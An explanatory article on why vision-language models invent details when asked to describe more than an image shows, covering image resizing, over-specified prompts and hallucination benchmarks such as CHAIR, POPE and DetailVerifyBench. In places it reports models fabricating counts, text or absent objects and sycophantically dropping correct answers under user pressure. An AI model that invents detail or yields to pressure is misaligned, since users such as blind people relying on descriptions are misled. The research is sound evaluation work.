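# Invented detail in vision-language models asked to describe more than they can see

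## What it means to ask for more detail than a model can see

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply. These models are also called LVLMs, MLLMs or LMMs in papers. People use them to caption photographs, read labels and receipts, and describe surroundings to blind users. ChatGPT and Claude act as vision-language models when someone attaches a picture.

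The replies sometimes contain invented detail, which is specific content that the image does not support, such as a serial number for a plate too blurred to read or a baseball cap on a bareheaded batter. Invented detail is a kind of hallucination, which Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) defined in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* as a disagreement between what an image shows and what the model writes about it. Often the model has misread the picture, but sometimes the request contributes to the error. Someone asks for everything in the picture, or for the exact wording of a distant sign, and the model returns as much detail as they asked for, whether or not the image shows that much.

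In *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used this effect deliberately to produce hallucinations to study, because ordinary captions were too short and cautious to supply enough. Their prompt asked for tiny background objects, materials, colour codes, visible text and exact counts. They barred the model from answering "unclear" or "unknown" and told it to fill in anything ambiguous from common sense. Four of the five people who checked one resulting claim, that a boat was made of wood, failed to notice that it was wrong.

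### From pixels to words

Most vision-language models consist of an image encoder, a connector and a language model. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes this layout for Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba. The older models in this field share it.

Before any of the three parts runs, software resizes the picture to dimensions the encoder accepts, or cuts it into tiles. It then divides the result into small squares called patches, commonly 14 or 16 pixels on a side. The image encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises what the patch contains. The connector, usually a small network, converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. Many connectors also merge neighbouring vectors to save computation. Qwen3-VL's connector, for example, compresses each 2 × 2 block into a single "visual token". The image vectors then sit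 in the language model's context next to the words of the user's request, like the vectors for any other token, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes for the earlier Qwen 2.5 VL models.

The language model then writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it and repeats. The probabilities always add up to one, so there is always a token to pick, even when the visual evidence runs out. Suppose the image vectors carry almost no information about the third digit of a phone number. Some digit will still be more probable than the others, mostly because of the language prior, which is what the model expects from text patterns alone, such as a chair beside a table. The model can also write "I can't read that", but those words have to be more probable than the digits. A request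 that demands digits presumably makes that less likely.

### How much of the picture survives

In a photo 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high, a person can zoom in and read a shop sign whose letters are 60 pixels tall. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from Liu, Li and colleagues' *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), takes in the same photo as a square 336 pixels on a side. That size was typical of 2023 models, though some took only 224.

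Shrinking 4,000 pixels to 336 multiplies every length by 0.084. The letters end up about 5 pixels tall, while each patch in the model's grid is 14 pixels on a side. Each patch covers a square of the original about 167 pixels across, so several letters and some of the wall around them share one vector.

Models from 2025 and 2026 take in more than earlier models, in several ways. Gemma 3, a 2025 model from Google, uses a fixed input size of 896 × 896 pixels, or 4,096 patches, which it averages down to 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Qianfan-VL splits a picture into as many as 12 tiles of 448 × 448 pixels and adds one shrunken copy of the whole picture to preserve the overall layout (*Qianfan-VL*, 2025). The Qwen series dropped the fixed size with Qwen2-VL, according to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), and its models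 now produce more tokens for a larger picture. By the arithmetic in *VTCBench* (2025), an 896 × 896 image becomes 784 tokens in Qwen3-VL, about three times as many as Gemma 3 uses.

The companies behind the big commercial models publish the models' image limits. For Claude 4.7 and later, Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, gives a maximum of 2,576 pixels on the long edge and 4,784 visual tokens, each covering 28 × 28 pixels. For other Claude models, both limits are 1,568. OpenAI's developer guide lists three settings for GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model that uses 32-pixel patches: "low" fits the picture inside 512 × 512 pixels, "high" allows 2,500 patches, and "original" does not resize a photo of this size. Applying those rules to the shop sign (using Anthropic's published resizing code for Claude) gives roughly the following.

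| Model and setting | Width of the photo after resizing | Height of a 60-pixel letter | Side of the square behind one visual token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (2023) | 336 px | 5 px | 14 px |
| GPT-6 Astra, "low" | 512 px | 8 px | 32 px |
| Gemma 3 | 896 px | 13 px | 56 px |
| Claude, standard tier | 1,270 px | 19 px | 28 px |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | 1,830 px | 27 px | 32 px |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,210 px | 33 px | 28 px |
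| GPT-6 Astra, "original" | 4,000 px | 60 px | 32 px |

A current model can receive the sign intact, and GPT-6 Astra does so by default. But if a developer picks "low" to save tokens, the same model receives not much more detail than models did in 2023.

Even when a detail's pixels reach the model, the model may fail to identify it. Many image encoders descend from CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, and CLIP's training concentrates on the salient objects in a picture. The survey by Liu and colleagues attributed errors about backgrounds, counts and relations between objects to this focus. OpenAI still lists small text among its models' weaknesses and advises users to enlarge it. Anthropic warns that resizing can make text less legible, and that Claude may hallucinate on low-quality, rotated or very small images. The perceptual limit is the point at which a detail is too small,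 blurred, hidden or crowded for a given model to identify reliably. Finding it requires testing the model, because pixel sizes alone don't determine it.

### When an instruction asks for too much

An instruction is over-specified if it asks for detail that a given model cannot reliably recover from a given image. For example, "What does the sign say?" is over-specified for LLaVA-1.5 looking at the 4,000-pixel photo, but it may be a reasonable question if the photo is cropped to the sign.

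Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Visual Gap*, found a way to measure this. They took long, careful captions that people had written, had a language model turn each caption into questions, and put the questions to a small vision-language model several times over. The difficulty of a question is the share of wrong answers:

difficulty = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + right answers)

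In one worked example, a model answers questions about a photo of a monorail in Las Vegas. It names the vehicle correctly in 6 tries out of 10, a difficulty of 0.4, and gets the number of limousines parked under the track right in 4 out of 10, a difficulty of 0.6. With a difficulty threshold of 0.5, the type of vehicle counts as known to the model and the number of limousines as unknown. Human-written captions averaged 122 words, and for each of three small models, a caption contained the answers to about six unknown questions. Some questions were unknown to all three models, and each model also had some unknowns of its own.

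Under this definition, a caption that a person finds thorough can be over-specified for one model and fine for another. The word "reliably" also requires choosing a threshold, since a model that gets the limousines right 4 times in 10 has some evidence about them, but less than stating "three limousines" implies.

The limousines and the sign in the shrunken photo are details that are present in the image but below the model's perceptual limit. A person can give the correct answer, and a better model, or the same model with a sharper image, might too. A model that can't make out the detail can still answer more coarsely ("several vehicles", "a sign with writing on it"), which is how Yanuka and colleagues rewrote their captions.

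Other details are hidden or illegible to anyone looking at the image. *VB*, a benchmark about visibility (Tripathi, 2026), sorts the reasons: something blocks the view, the thing is out of frame, the scene is too dark or distant, the print would need magnification, or the property isn't visual (a device's PIN, for example). Even a better model could not read a room number hidden behind a coat. The model should abstain, which means saying that the image does not show the answer. A new photo can make the answer visible. Tripathi made the test pairs by physically re-shooting scenes, stepping closer to a screen or moving the thing in the way, and a question that can't be answered from one photo becomes easy to answer from the next.

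The remaining possibility is that the object isn't there. *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) includes questions about absent objects that would fit the scene. One baseball photo has a bat, a belt and sunglasses but no cap, and the question is "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" A good reply would say that there is no cap, whereas "I can't make out the logo" would wrongly imply that there is one.

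These cases overlap. If nobody can read the fine print in a phone photo, it may be illegible to anyone or only below the model's limit, depending on whether the original file holds more detail than the person's screen shows. *Tone Matters* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic pictures with the key information removed, including blurred text and a clock without hands. Asking what time the clock shows falls somewhere between asking about an illegible detail and asking about an absent object, because the clock is there but its hands are not. No specific time is correct, so the experimenters can count any definite answer as invented.

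### A test for the request's share of the blame

Some of these errors would have happened even without the demand for detail. Testing the same model on the same image with a less demanding request helps separate them from the rest. If the model is then accurate or expresses doubt, the demand for detail contributed to the original error. An error that appears however the request is worded is ordinary hallucination, and rewording the request won't help much.

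*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a clear example. A model correctly answers three when asked how many waterlilies are in a picture, but describes four when told to describe the four waterlilies in it. The experiment kept only images on which the model had counted correctly when the question didn't suggest a number.

Many of the questions in VizWiz, a collection of photos and questions from blind people, can't be answered from the photo. Liu and colleagues added one line to LLaVA-1.5's prompt telling the model to respond "Unanswerable" when the information was insufficient. The share of unanswerable questions it declined to answer (its abstention recall) rose from 11.1% to 67.8%. So for over half of these questions, the model had answered under the original prompt when it could have declined. The remaining third or so look more like ordinary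 hallucination, or at least like a problem that one sentence of permission doesn't fix.

A model can pass this test under a looser request by omitting the detail in question. If told to "describe this briefly", it may leave out the sign and so avoid misreading it, but that doesn't show whether it could have read the sign. It is more informative to ask about the same detail in both versions and vary only the pressure to answer or the permission to abstain, as the VizWiz prompt did. Even then, whether a model can see a detail is a matter of degree. In the waterlily experiment, the models assigned lower probability to the correct count as the number of objects grew, so a right answer to the plain question was sometimes uncertain, and both weak vision and pressure from the prompt contributed to the errors.

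### Neighbouring errors

Misrecognition is the most ordinary of the errors that resemble invented detail. The model gives the wrong name or colour for an object that is large enough to see. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark hallucinations in model output, using "invention" for things that are not in the image, "mischaracterization" for things that are there but wrongly described, and other labels for misread text and miscounts. (They told annotators not to mark hedges such as "it looks like", because expressing uncertainty is desirable.) These labels describe the error but not its cause. A model might misread a sign because it confused two similar letters, or because the prompt required a reading when the letters were 5 pixels tall. The output looks the same in both cases, and the causes can be distinguished only by comparing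 requests.

A false presupposition is something a question takes for granted that is not true of the image, like the batter's cap. Khayatan and colleagues distinguish it from failures of perception and from language priors, and the models they tested did worse on such questions than on direct ones like "Is there a cap?" Every request to describe an absent object contains a false presupposition. The other cases can also involve one, because an instruction to read a serial number presupposes that the number is legible. An over-specified instruction differs in that its presupposition can be true for a person but false for the model.

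Models also agree with users' mistaken claims, which researchers call sycophancy. In the usual experiment, the model gives an answer and the user disputes it. Shah (2026), in *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3*, ran 76,800 two-turn "gaslighting" prompts of this kind on 12 open models, and *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) cites earlier work in which models dropped correct answers under pressure despite the evidence in the image. In these experiments, the user supplies the false content. A user who asks for the number on a blurred access card supplies only the expectation of a number, and the model makes up the digits. The waterlily prompt falls between these cases because the user gives the wrong count, four, and the model then invents the fourth flower.

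### No settled name

Anyone searching for this research has to try several terms. In *HallE-Control*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2023) used "unwarranted inference" for descriptions with finer detail than the vision part of the model can ground. That is probably the closest match to invented detail under an over-specified instruction, although they were writing mainly about training captions and whole objects. The waterlily work and Khayatan and colleagues' work, which appeared three months apart, both use "prompt-induced hallucination", the first for an overstated count and the second for a false presupposition. *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses "tone-induced hallucination" for an effect that appeared most reliably when the prompt asked for missing text or times.

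"Visual sycophancy" has the least consistent meaning of these terms. Hong, Jiang and colleagues use it for a model that abandons the visual evidence to follow a suggestive or coercive prompt. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, use it for a model that detects a blank image but commits to an answer anyway, with no pressure from the user. They note that "visual akrasia", acting against one's own better evidence, would have worked as well. Rates of visual sycophancy from the two papers therefore aren't comparable, since one experiment increases the pressure in the prompt and the other blacks out the image.

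## How invented detail in captions is counted

Counting the invented detail in a caption requires checking each claim against the image. Most researchers save labour by checking only the objects. Their usual measure is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), when captions were typically one sentence long. *Tell Models Where to Deviate* (2026), a paper on reducing hallucination, still reports CHAIR scores, but for detailed descriptions of 500 photos.

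### CHAIR and coverage

CHAIR compares a model's caption with a list of the objects in the picture. The photos come from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which annotators outlined objects of 80 types and wrote several short captions per photo. The list combines objects from the outlines and the annotators' captions, because using only one of these sources made hallucination rates look too high. Software searches the model's caption for the 80 types and their synonyms, so "woman" counts as a person. Any object it finds that is not on the list counts as invented.

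CHAIR_I = invented objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIR_S = captions with at least one invented object ÷ all captions

Zhai and colleagues added a third number in 2023, to show how much of the picture a caption describes:

coverage = reference objects that the caption mentions ÷ all reference objects

Suppose a photo's reference list has eight objects: person, laptop, table, cup, chair, bottle, clock and potted plant. A model writes: "A woman is typing on a laptop at a wooden table. There is a dog next to her and a cup by her hand." The caption mentions five objects from CHAIR's vocabulary (person, laptop, table, dog, cup), but the photo has no dog.

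- CHAIR_I = 1 ÷ 5 = 20%
- CHAIR_S = 1 ÷ 1 = 100%
- coverage = 4 ÷ 8 = 50%

The original CHAIR_S formula counts sentences instead of whole captions, which made little difference when captions had only one sentence. Here it would give 1 ÷ 2 = 50%. *Tell Models Where to Deviate* counts whole captions, so anyone comparing CHAIR_S between papers has to check which version each one used.

None of these numbers would change if the table were actually made of glass, because CHAIR doesn't check materials, colours, quantities or text. A made-up brand name on the cup wouldn't be counted either, nor would an invented chandelier, since chandeliers aren't among the 80 object types. This is a serious gap for studying over-specified instructions, which often ask for that sort of detail.

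### Why short captions look clean

If the model had stopped after its first sentence, CHAIR_I and CHAIR_S would both be zero, and only coverage, at 3 ÷ 8, would show how little the caption described. Zhai and colleagues found this problem in InstructBLIP, an open model from 2023. It had by far the best CHAIR scores of the four models they compared, but its captions averaged 2.3 words and mentioned less than one object on average.

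They responded with CCEval, a test for detailed captions that works as follows:

1. Take 100 random images from Visual Genome, another collection of annotated photos, and list the annotated objects in each.
2. Ask every model to describe each image in detail.
3. Have GPT-4 extract the objects from each caption.
4. Have GPT-4 match those objects to the list, which replaces CHAIR's fixed table of synonyms.
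5. Compute CHAIR_I, CHAIR_S and coverage, along with the average number of words and objects per caption.

| Model | Words (CHAIR) | Objects (CHAIR) | CHAIR_I (CHAIR) | Words (CCEval) | Objects (CCEval) | CHAIR_I (CCEval) | Coverage (CCEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP 7B | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.7% | 108 | 8.0 | 22.3% | 29.8% |
| LLaVA 7B | 42.5 | 3.7 | 9.1% | 92 | 9.2 | 19.7% | 32.7% |
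| Shikra 7B | 91.2 | 7.5 | 16.6% | 109 | 9.1 | 24.4% | 33.3% |
| LLaVA 13B | 90.2 | 7.6 | 18.4% | 108 | 9.3 | 23.8% | 33.6% |

Multiplying the average number of objects mentioned per caption by CHAIR_I gives the average number of invented objects per caption. For InstructBLIP, this rose from about one in every 70 captions to nearly two per caption.

Length probably doesn't explain the whole increase in CHAIR_I, because the images, the reference lists and the matching method changed too. Shikra and LLaVA 13B wrote captions only about 20% longer under CCEval, but their CHAIR_I still rose by 5 to 8 points. InstructBLIP's rose by more than 20 points, and its apparent advantage over the other models mostly disappeared.

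Another problem with CHAIR_S is that it rises as captions mention more objects, even if the model is no more likely to invent each one. Suppose every object a model mentions has a 5% chance of being invented, independently of the others. A caption with one object then has a 5% chance of containing an error, a caption with 10 objects has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and a caption with 20 has a 64% chance. CHAIR_I is the better measure of whether the risk per object also rises as captions get longer.

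CCEval doesn't enforce a caption length. The four models wrote captions of similar length in response to the same prompt because their training examples of detailed captions came from a similar source. For other models, Zhai and colleagues suggested adjusting the prompt or setting minimum and maximum lengths. With only 100 captions, a CHAIR_S of 72% has a margin of error of about 9 points, which is precise enough to show that all four models invented objects often but not to rank them with much confidence. CCEval and its grader also date from 2023, and the method still checks only whether objects exist.

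### Why yes/no questions missed the problem

The other common test, POPE, uses questions like "Is there a dog in the image?" instead of captions. Half of the questions are about objects that are present. The absent objects come from three sets: objects chosen at random, objects that are frequent in the data ("popular"), and objects that often appear with what is in the picture ("adversarial"). The last set is meant to detect models that rely on the language prior.

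Shikra did best on POPE, with 83% accuracy on the adversarial set against 57% for LLaVA 7B. But on CCEval, Shikra did worst of the four models, with the highest CHAIR_I, and LLaVA 7B did best. LLaVA 7B's captions were somewhat shorter, which may have lowered its score. Zhai and colleagues concluded that yes/no tests don't consistently capture hallucination in detailed captions.

POPE scores don't directly measure how often a model invents objects in captions. LLaVA 7B answered "yes" to 87% of the adversarial questions, so much of its poor score came from a habit of agreeing. That habit matters less in a caption, where no one has asked about a particular object. The model has to choose eight or nine objects itself, and the text it has already written makes some objects more likely than others. A model can correctly deny that there is a dog when asked and still include one in a description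 of a living room. POPE also asks only about whole objects of common types, so it doesn't test whether a model can read a label.

POPE is now largely too easy for newer models. According to *RePOPE* (2025), which corrected the labels that POPE takes from MSCOCO, many models get over 90% right both on objects that are present and on objects that are absent. The corrections changed the ranking of models, and in the random set they nearly doubled the number of false "yes" answers for most models. *DASH* (2025) also found so many labelling mistakes among the few remaining false positives that it called POPE saturated. *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 6,000 human judgements between pairs of detailed captions, and POPE scores did little to separate the models that people preferred from the rest.

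POPE has not gone away, though. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that no measure of faithfulness has become standard and that researchers usually report CHAIR and POPE together. There is also a version for captions, OPOPE, which takes POPE's objects and checks whether a freely written caption mentions them. *Tell Models Where to Deviate* combines its precision P (the share of mentioned objects that are present) and recall R (the share of present objects that the caption mentions) into one score:

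F = (1 + β²)PR ÷ (β²P + R), with β = 0.2

Such a small β gives precision nearly all the weight, so terse captions score well here too. A caption with 90% precision that leaves out 70% of the objects scores 0.84, whereas the balanced version (β = 1) would give it 0.45.

### Correct details that count as errors

CHAIR can also flag objects that a model has mentioned correctly. In *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2024) had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 MSCOCO photos and checked every object CHAIR flagged. They judged over 55% of the flags to be unjustified.

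Some of CHAIR's false positives came from crude word matching. It counted an orange in "orange juice", a bowl in "toilet bowl" and a passenger in a phrase about passenger seating. It also flagged a car in a caption stating that there were no cars, so a model can score worse for noting that an object is absent than for not mentioning it. The rest came from incomplete references. People writing short captions rarely mention a laptop's keyboard, a distant traffic light or the table under everything else, so a model that correctly mentions them appears to have invented them.

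The 55% figure combines the two causes, which need different fixes. A language model can recognise a phrase like "toilet bowl", as in CCEval, but it can't add a traffic light that annotators left off the list. Such omissions become a bigger problem as captions get more detailed, because annotators are most likely to leave out small background objects. Some of the apparent rise in hallucination with longer captions may therefore be an artefact of incomplete annotation.

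If the same share held for a model with a CHAIR_I of 15%, correcting the wrong flags would bring its rate below 7%. Counting the invented objects that CHAIR missed, such as the chandelier, would raise the rate, but Feng and colleagues checked only the flagged objects, so we can't tell by how much.

One partial fix is ALOHa, a 2024 measure that *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) used for detailed captions. A language model extracts the objects mentioned in the caption and matches them to objects from the human captions and objects that a detector finds in the image. The detector adds some objects the annotators left out, though it presumably misses small and blurred ones too. Feng and colleagues instead dropped word lists and used CLIP, an image-text matching model, to compare parts of the caption with regions of the image. Their measure therefore depends on a model with some of the same perceptual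 weaknesses as the models it grades.

### Measuring more than objects

In *PerturboLLaVA*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed HalFscore, which extends the counting to attributes and relations. GPT-4o breaks a caption into triplets, such as ⟨table, is, wooden⟩ and ⟨dog, next to, woman⟩ for the made-up caption above. It does the same for a reference caption, joins each set of triplets into a graph and compares the two graphs. The references are long human-written descriptions of 1,000 images from the Densely Captioned Images dataset.

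precision = generated concepts that match the reference ÷ all generated concepts

recall = generated concepts that match the reference ÷ all reference concepts

HalFscore = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Recall, like coverage, prevents a model from getting a high score with a very short caption. The best model in the paper, Ovis1.6, had 61.5% precision and 50.3% recall, for a HalFscore of 55.4. LLaVA-1.5 scored 49.2. Ovis1.6 had no match for 38.5% of its concepts. Objects accounted for about 22 of those percentage points, relations for 12 and attributes for 5.

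Chen and colleagues define a hallucination as a concept that contradicts the reference, but their formula counts every unmatched concept as one. Even a dense description omits things, so some unmatched concepts may be true, which is a milder form of the problem with reference lists. The score therefore doesn't show that more than a third of what Ovis1.6 writes is false. Precision and recall correlated with human ratings at 0.81 and 0.78, compared with 0.72 for a benchmark in which a language model gives one overall grade. These results are encouraging, but they cover only four models, with 12 comparisons each.

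HalFscore and CHAIR can also rank models differently on how much they invent. Two modified versions of LLaVA-1.5 in the same paper had CHAIR_I scores of 4.7% and 10.4%, meaning that the first invented less than half as large a share of the objects it mentioned. But the second had slightly higher precision on HalFscore, at 59.5% to 57.7%. A model can evidently learn to mention fewer doubtful objects without becoming much more accurate about everything else.

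### Finding the wrong words in a long caption

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DetailVerifyBench*, avoided reference lists by having people correct the captions. Gemini 3 Pro described 1,000 images in an average of about 200 words each, following prompts that asked for verifiable facts and not for moods or guesses about the story. Annotators compared each caption with its image and fixed the errors while changing as little else as possible. Comparing the text before and after the corrections gives the exact position of each error. The annotators cross-checked one another's work, and batches had to reach 97% accuracy to pass. (The annotation company charged 17 yuan for a caption with errors and 12 for one without, to encourage thorough checking. This may also have encouraged people to find errors in borderline cases.)

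| Type of image (200 each) | Average words | Captions with an error | Error locations | Words per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scenes | 148 | 26% | 69 | 429 |
| Charts | 197 | 41% | 192 | 205 |
| Software screenshots | 196 | 68% | 274 | 143 |
| Film posters | 257 | 90% | 576 | 89 |
| Film frames | 214 | 88% | 613 | 70 |

Caption length explains little of the difference between these types of image, as the last column (total words divided by the number of error locations) shows. Captions of film frames are about one and a half times as long as captions of natural scenes but have six times as many errors per word. Natural scenes, which CHAIR and POPE mainly use, are the easiest images for a recent model. Misread text is the most common error in screenshots and charts, while wrong spatial relations are the most common in film frames and posters. Checking captions against a list of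 objects would miss most of these errors.

The benchmark mainly tests whether models can find the errors. A model receives the image and the caption and must copy the caption with the wrong words marked. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, computed over individual tokens. The best model, Qwen3.5-397B, scored 0.13. About 15% of the tokens it marked were actually wrong, and it found about 16% of all the wrong tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.12, and Gemini 3 Pro, which had written the captions, scored 0.10. Misread text was the easiest type of error to catch, but Gemini 3 Pro found only 40% of it.

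These scores are so low that using a model to check long captions against the image, without a human reference, would be unreliable. However, exact marking of words is a strict standard, and models released since the paper appeared in April 2026 may do better. GPT-4 in CCEval and GPT-4o in HalFscore have an easier task because they compare one text with another.

Wang and colleagues also made a cheaper version with artificial errors. One model changed details in the corrected captions, and a second model tried to spot the changes without seeing the image. Over two rounds, the pipeline discarded the changes it caught, leaving only those that sounded plausible. Models found these artificial errors much more easily than the real ones, with a best F1 of 0.66 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Wang and colleagues suggest that real errors are more entangled with the rest of the caption. Both versions ranked the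 models similarly (a rank correlation of 0.86), so the artificial errors are useful for comparing detectors, but scores on them greatly overstate how well a detector would do on a model's own mistakes.

### Fill-in-the-blank tests

A cloze test, in which someone fills in missing words, can distinguish leaving a detail out from getting it wrong. In *Omni-Captioner*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) built one called Omni-Cloze. It uses short video clips with sound, but the method would also work for still images. Each of the 2,320 clips has a human-checked passage with 30 blanks for details such as the colour of someone's shirt. The model being tested describes the clip without seeing the blanks. A language model then fills them in using only that description, choosing for each from the correct answer, three plausible wrong ones and "Not Given".

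A wrong choice counts as a hallucination and "Not Given" as an omission. The table below shows how three of the models did on the visual blanks. The last column gives wrong answers as a share of all the blanks for which the description gave an answer.

| Model | Correct | Not Given | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| video-SALMONN 13B | 3.5% | 95.0% | 1.5% | 30% |
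| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.8% | 53.3% | 5.9% | 13% |
| Omni-Captioner 7B | 54.6% | 33.4% | 12.0% | 18% |

Video-SALMONN has the lowest published hallucination rate of the three, at 1.5%, but it hardly describes anything. When its descriptions do supply an answer, the answer is wrong nearly a third of the time. InstructBLIP's 2.3-word caption is a similar case, except that here the results show the omissions.

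Omni-Cloze's accuracy scores correlate strongly (0.91) with human judgements of how detailed the descriptions are, which isn't quite the same as how truthful they are. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, the test can't detect inventions outside the blanks. If a description adds a dog and no blank concerns a dog, the score stays the same. "Not Given" also covers both a model that writes "the sign is too blurred to read" and one that doesn't mention the sign, so they get the same mark, although only the first has abstained.

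### Longer is not the same as more specific

CCEval compares captions with similar numbers of words and objects, assuming they are about equally detailed. But "a brown terrier with a torn ear" makes more claims that could be wrong than "a dog" does, even though both mention one object.

Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) measured specificity separately from length in *When More Words Say Less*. They count a description as specific if it picks out its own image from many others. They used CLIP to score how well each description fitted every image in a set of 5,000 from MSCOCO, and recorded where the description's own image ranked, with 1 being the best.

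GPT-4o-mini prepared two kinds of longer caption from the human-written ones. "Verbose" captions add words but no information, as in "In the current situation, there are a total of three girls". "Composite" captions merge the facts from all five human captions of an image. The average rank was 12 for composite captions, 27 for the originals and 34 for the verbose ones. When 30 people chose between composite and verbose captions of matched length, they preferred the composite ones.

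Kapur and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini describe the images under different limits on length. Asking it to be as concise as possible made the descriptions much shorter and slightly more specific, improving the average rank by about two places. With a cap of 200 characters, ranks were about ten places worse than for the concise descriptions, after allowing for length. The researchers suggest that asking for concision lets the model choose what matters most, while a hard cap may cut the description off arbitrarily.

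This weakens the case for instructions that demand length in order to get useful detail. It doesn't show that the concise descriptions were more accurate, since the experiment didn't count their errors, and specificity and accuracy are only loosely related in this measure. When the researchers had GPT-4o-mini introduce one false detail into each of 37 verified captions, the average rank worsened from 17 to 31, but they warn that some false details can still help to single out an image. They also tested only one small model and had to leave out longer descriptions because CLIP accepts only 77 tokens, so the finding may not apply to the 200-word captions in DetailVerifyBench.

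### Whether the model could have seen the detail

All of these methods would treat the invented dog the same way whatever caused it. There may have been a dark bag beside the woman, only a few pixels wide after resizing, that the model couldn't identify. Or the floor beside her may have been empty and in plain view, and the model added a dog because people often mention dogs when they describe homes. CHAIR_I is 20% in both cases, although only in the first did the answer lie beyond the model's perceptual limit.

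The finer categories in DetailVerifyBench also don't show whether an error came from weak vision or the language prior, because they describe what is wrong (a colour, a number, some text) and not how legible it was. In one of its screenshots, the caption mentions a Safari icon that isn't in the row of icons on a Mac's screen. The icons are tiny, which suggests weak vision, but Safari normally appears there, which suggests the language prior.

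Better annotation alone wouldn't help much, because it could record the size of every real object, but an invented object has no size. Finding out what a model could see requires a second measurement on the same model and image. One option is to ask repeated direct questions, as Yanuka and colleagues did to estimate difficulty. Another is to use a sharper copy of the picture, as in the resolution experiments that Zhai and colleagues ran alongside CCEval.

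## What happens as descriptions get longer

In most tests of models from 2023 and 2024, longer descriptions contained more invented objects, and those objects made up a larger share of everything the model mentioned. Researchers disagree about why. Length itself could cause more errors, because every mistake becomes part of the text that the model builds on. Or the model may run out of things it can recognise and keep writing, in which case the errors would be due more to the request for a long description. Some newer models write longer descriptions without a higher rate of error, which complicates both explanations.

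### A straight line for each model

In *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked 12 models to describe the same 256 MSCOCO photos in response to 25 instructions, ranging from "Describe the image in one sentence" to a request for a "comprehensive and in-depth description". For each model and instruction, they calculated the average caption length and the CHAIR scores, then fitted a straight line through each model's 25 points.

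The line for mPLUG-Owl2, an open model from 2023, fitted almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99):

CHAIR_I (%) = 0.174 × words + 0.453

By this formula, 3.9% of the objects in a 20-word caption are invented, compared with 17.9% in a 100-word caption. The correlations for the other 11 models ranged from 0.75 to 0.98.

CHAIR_S rose much more steeply, from 8% of mPLUG-Owl2's captions at 20 words to 49% at 80 words. Part of that rise occurs because longer captions mention more objects, so the increase in CHAIR_I is more informative.

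The growth in CHAIR_I also understates how often the additional objects are invented, because the average includes the objects that short captions mention too, which are invented less often. mPLUG-Owl2's line gives 9.2% at 50 words and 17.9% at 100. If the longer caption mentions twice as many objects, and the first half still carry a 9.2% risk of being invented, the second half must carry a risk of about 27% (2 × 17.9 − 9.2). This is a rough estimate, since the 100-word captions were separate captions and not continuations of the 50-word ones. Some of the extra objects counted as invented were probably real but missing from the reference lists, like some of those that Feng and colleagues checked.

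Wei and colleagues used the lines to build an evaluation method called LeHaCE. It compares models at the same caption length, so that models with short captions get no advantage, and it reports the slope of each line as a separate score. They repeated the test on NoCaps, a set of photos chosen to include objects that MSCOCO lacks. The table gives CHAIR_I for five of the models.

| Model | MSCOCO, 20 words | MSCOCO, 80 words | NoCaps, 20 words | NoCaps, 80 words |
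|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 2.4% | 10.6% | 6.5% | 17.6% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 3.9% | 14.3% | 6.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini-Pro-Vision | 4.3% | 7.1% | 12.8% | 20.0% |
| LLaVA | 7.2% | 10.5% | 12.7% | 18.1% |
| Otter | 8.8% | 20.5% | 15.5% | 26.1% |

InstructBLIP was the most accurate model at 20 words, but on MSCOCO its error rate rose so quickly as captions got longer that Gemini-Pro-Vision, an early commercial model from Google, became more accurate. The choice of photos mattered as much as length. Gemini-Pro-Vision and LLaVA both invented a larger share of objects in 20-word captions of NoCaps photos than in 80-word captions of MSCOCO photos. Wei and colleagues say this is because most of these models were trained on MSCOCO.

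### Equal lengths, unequal error rates

Wei and colleagues concluded that instructions affect hallucination only indirectly, by changing how much the model writes. If so, two instructions that produce captions of the same length should also produce similar error rates. The detailed results in their appendix often fit this prediction, but there are large exceptions. These are four of the results for LLaMA-Adapter-v2, another open model from 2023:

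| Instruction | Average words | CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|
| "Describe this image." | 88 | 19.4% |
| "Describe this image in detail." | 90 | 20.0% |
| "Give a thorough account of what is depicted in this image." | 85 | 13.1% |
| "Can you describe the scene in the image in great detail?" | 85 | 8.5% |

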